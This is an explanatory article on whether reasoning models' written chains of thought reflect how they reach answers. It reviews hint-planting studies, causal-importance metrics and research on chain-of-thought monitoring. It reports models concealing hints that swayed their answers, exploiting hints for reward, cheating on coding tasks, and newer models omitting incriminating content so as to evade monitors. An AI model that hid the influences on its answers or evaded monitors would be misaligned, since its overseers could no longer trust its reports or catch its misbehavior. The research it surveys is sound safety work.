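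For a model like R1-Zero, a direct test would need hundreds or thousands of samples per problem from both V3-Base and the trained model, on problems written after the base model's training data ended. Someone would have to read the rare correct solutions to rule out lucky guesses. The results would also have to be reported for each problem, because problems the model has learned to solve and problems it can no longer solve can cancel out in an average.

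## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

R1's long chains of thought show how the model got its answers only if they are faithful, which is researchers' term for reasoning that states what in fact led to the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, as when an arithmetic slip in the text leads to a wrong result. Reasoning with no visible errors can be unfaithful, since a model may pick an option because the prompt suggested it, then write a tidy derivation that never mentions the suggestion.

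Researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it, or they cut or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They use these indirect tests because they can't yet read the causes of an answer directly from the model's internal activity.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested prompted reasoning by adding misleading hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

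Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave a similar test to reasoning models:

1. The model reasons about a multiple-choice question and picks, say, A.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a cue such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is B.
3. If the answer switches to B, another language model judges whether the reasoning attributes the switch to the cue. Merely repeating the cue doesn't count.

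R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the switched answers. V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model, did so in 7%. Other cues gave lower rates:

| Cue | R1 (%) | Best model without reasoning training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 59 | 13 |
| Long argument for one option | 34 | 2 |
| Black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 25 | 3 |
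| Answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6 | 0 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 |

In some of the cases where a model switched answers without mentioning the cue, it may have switched by chance. Models did this 1% to 5% of the time, while the cues typically made reasoning models switch 10% to 30% of the time. Chance switches affect R1 and V3 alike, but R1 writes much more, so it has more opportunities to mention the cue, which could explain part of its lead over V3.

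Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025, reports less encouraging results. The researchers added six types of hint to questions from GPQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so length did not indicate that an explanation was complete. Further reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. When training made a model exploit hints more often to earn reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

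Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

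Such figures depend on how researchers define an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. This difference makes it risky to compare R1's 39% with a newer model's rate in another study, but is far too small to explain the 50-point range within Young's results.

The kind of hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model has to discuss a hint that conflicts with its own working but has no need to mention one that agrees with it.

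People who read only the final response learn even less about what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the response did not. The reverse was true in only 0.5%. These keyword-based counts probably overstate how faithful the reasoning was, because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it followed the hint.

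### What an outcome reward leaves open

The verifiers for R1 and Magistral did not score the written reasoning, so the reward favors written steps only if they make a right answer more likely. If a model can solve the apple problem without written steps, a rollout that restates the question and then gives 9 gets the same reward as one that does the subtraction. In that case, the reward does not train the model to connect the text to the answer.

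An outcome reward doesn't penalize a model for admitting that a cue influenced its answer either, and Chua and Evans suspect that this helped R1. Developers of ordinary chat models often use a reward model that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. The reward model can't detect that a cue changed the answer, so it may give a lower score to reasoning that openly describes the cue's influence, as if that reasoning were confused. To test this, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that gave the same cued answer, only one of which mentioned the cue's influence. GPT-4o favored the responses that didn't mention it for every model and cue they tested. This evidence is indirect because they used GPT-4o in place of the developers' actual reward models.

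### Cutting the reasoning short

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, paraphrased it and added mistakes to it. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues asked whether RLVR makes answers depend more on that reasoning.

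Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They stop the reasoning after k tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability p<sub>k</sub> of the answer that it gave after all T tokens. Then they compute

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 during the second. With natural logarithms, JS is 0.37 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0, and the rest of the text makes no difference.

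The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the text contains enough for someone else to follow it. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can pass this test with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

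Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 had a CIR below 0.1. CIR and SR rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

A model can have a low CIR even when its reasoning was useful. In the example above, a model that needed the first quarter of its reasoning to find the answer and spent the rest checking it would have a CIR of only 0.09. The researchers therefore trained the same model to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned scored about 5 points lower on average than the one that answered directly. On the other puzzles, it scored 18 points higher. This comparison is much stronger evidence than CIR alone that the reasoning contributed little in the first group and a good deal in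 the second.

The low scores were not inevitable. For eight puzzles with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning:

| Explanations | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
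| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose with more explanations, from about 30% without any to between 50% and 63%. Adding CIR or SR to the reward is a remedy that needs no expert explanations. Rewarding one generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still improved when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before measuring it.

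The main experiments show that a rise in accuracy under RLVR doesn't prove that a model uses the reasoning it writes. They used a model with 3 billion weights and puzzles such as rotating a matrix, so they don't show that R1 ignores its written reasoning on competition mathematics. R1's cold start on readable solutions may have helped in the same way as o3-mini's explanations, but DeepSeek did not measure this.

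### The voice of R1's reasoning

R1's chains of thought are persuasive partly because of how they sound, which DeepSeek shaped in the cold start. It preferred examples that begin by working out what the problem requires, then reason, reflect and verify. For general requests, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also calls for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and reasoning that starts with the user's situation, including unstated needs.

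DeepSeek warned that R1's vivid reasoning style may lead to unwarranted trust, and it denies that the style shows human-like intelligence. A "wait" or "let me check" in R1's text may accompany a real check, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone.

DeepSeek calls the reasoning text it engineered for general requests "artificial", but reports that it helped the model notice format requirements and what users wanted. How natural a text sounds therefore doesn't show whether the answer depends on it.

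### When the text has to carry the work

The best argument for trusting the written reasoning is that a model can't solve some problems without it. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it writes something. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory, and argues that sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through it in the architecture behind nearly all leading models.

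The evidence mostly supports the view that the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots did not help a model the way written steps did. Reasoning also improved accuracy on the puzzles where Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured a high CIR or SR. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that most failures in hint tests came from questions the model could answer without written reasoning, so the text only justified an answer the model already had. When they made the reasoning necessary, a reader could almost always detect what they were looking for.

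Written reasoning matters for oversight even if it is incomplete. A monitor, usually another language model, reads an AI agent's reasoning and actions to catch misbehavior. For this, the reasoning has to reveal the misbehavior but doesn't have to include every influence on the agent. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that such monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on coding tasks. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it took more computing power to run.

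However, text can be necessary for an answer and still leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and measured how often the model was still right. If it is right with probability p<sub>with</sub> when the fact is present and p<sub>without</sub> when it is absent, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

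$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

For example, if removing the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, R is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Faithful reasoning should then mention the influence of sex in at least 20% of the correct responses.

In the experiments, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses in which the reasoning was necessary, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The responses almost never mentioned either influence. The calculation doesn't show which individual responses either attribute affected, but it rules out the possibility that the reasoning merely justified an answer the model already had.

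Bürger and colleagues explain how written reasoning can omit a factor that affected the answer. A model might need to write out the steps for converting laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in its diagnosis without writing anything about it. They expect monitoring to work when the monitored behavior requires many consecutive steps. On this view, a monitor has a good chance of catching a complicated plan but could easily miss a bias that changes a decision.

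### Reading the reasoning of newer models

In March 2026, there was good reason to think that models could not easily shape their reasoning to suit a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. No leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Longer reasoning lowered compliance, and reinforcement learning on mathematics cut it by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter model.

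OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence for evasion came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI also told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company had not intended.

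The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found the same trend more widely. Its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Models can now solve harder problems without written steps, and this is the most important result for the argument about hard problems. AISI estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that without writing any working, earlier models managed problems of about 6 minutes at most, while Astra managed problems of about 40 minutes. AIME, the benchmark on which R1 wrote thousands of tokens, allows three hours for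 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. By this rough comparison, a typical AIME question may no longer require written reasoning.

凤凰网 reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use. It thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehavior that needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

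Reinforcement learning may contribute to the decline, though the evidence is mixed. Guan and colleagues found that it did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they tested. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This seems to contradict OpenAI's March result, but that result came from a small model trained only on mathematics. Better base models also solve more problems without written steps, so some of the decline may come from general progress rather than reasoning training.

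*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so that outsiders can track changes in monitorability. Developers could also train models for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this worked even on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that it made their reasoning more faithful.

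Direct training is risky because a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write whatever scores well. OpenAI has committed to not putting such pressure on its leading models' reasoning. DeepSeek put some on R1's reasoning by rewarding harmlessness and keeping to one language. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains it reports would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.
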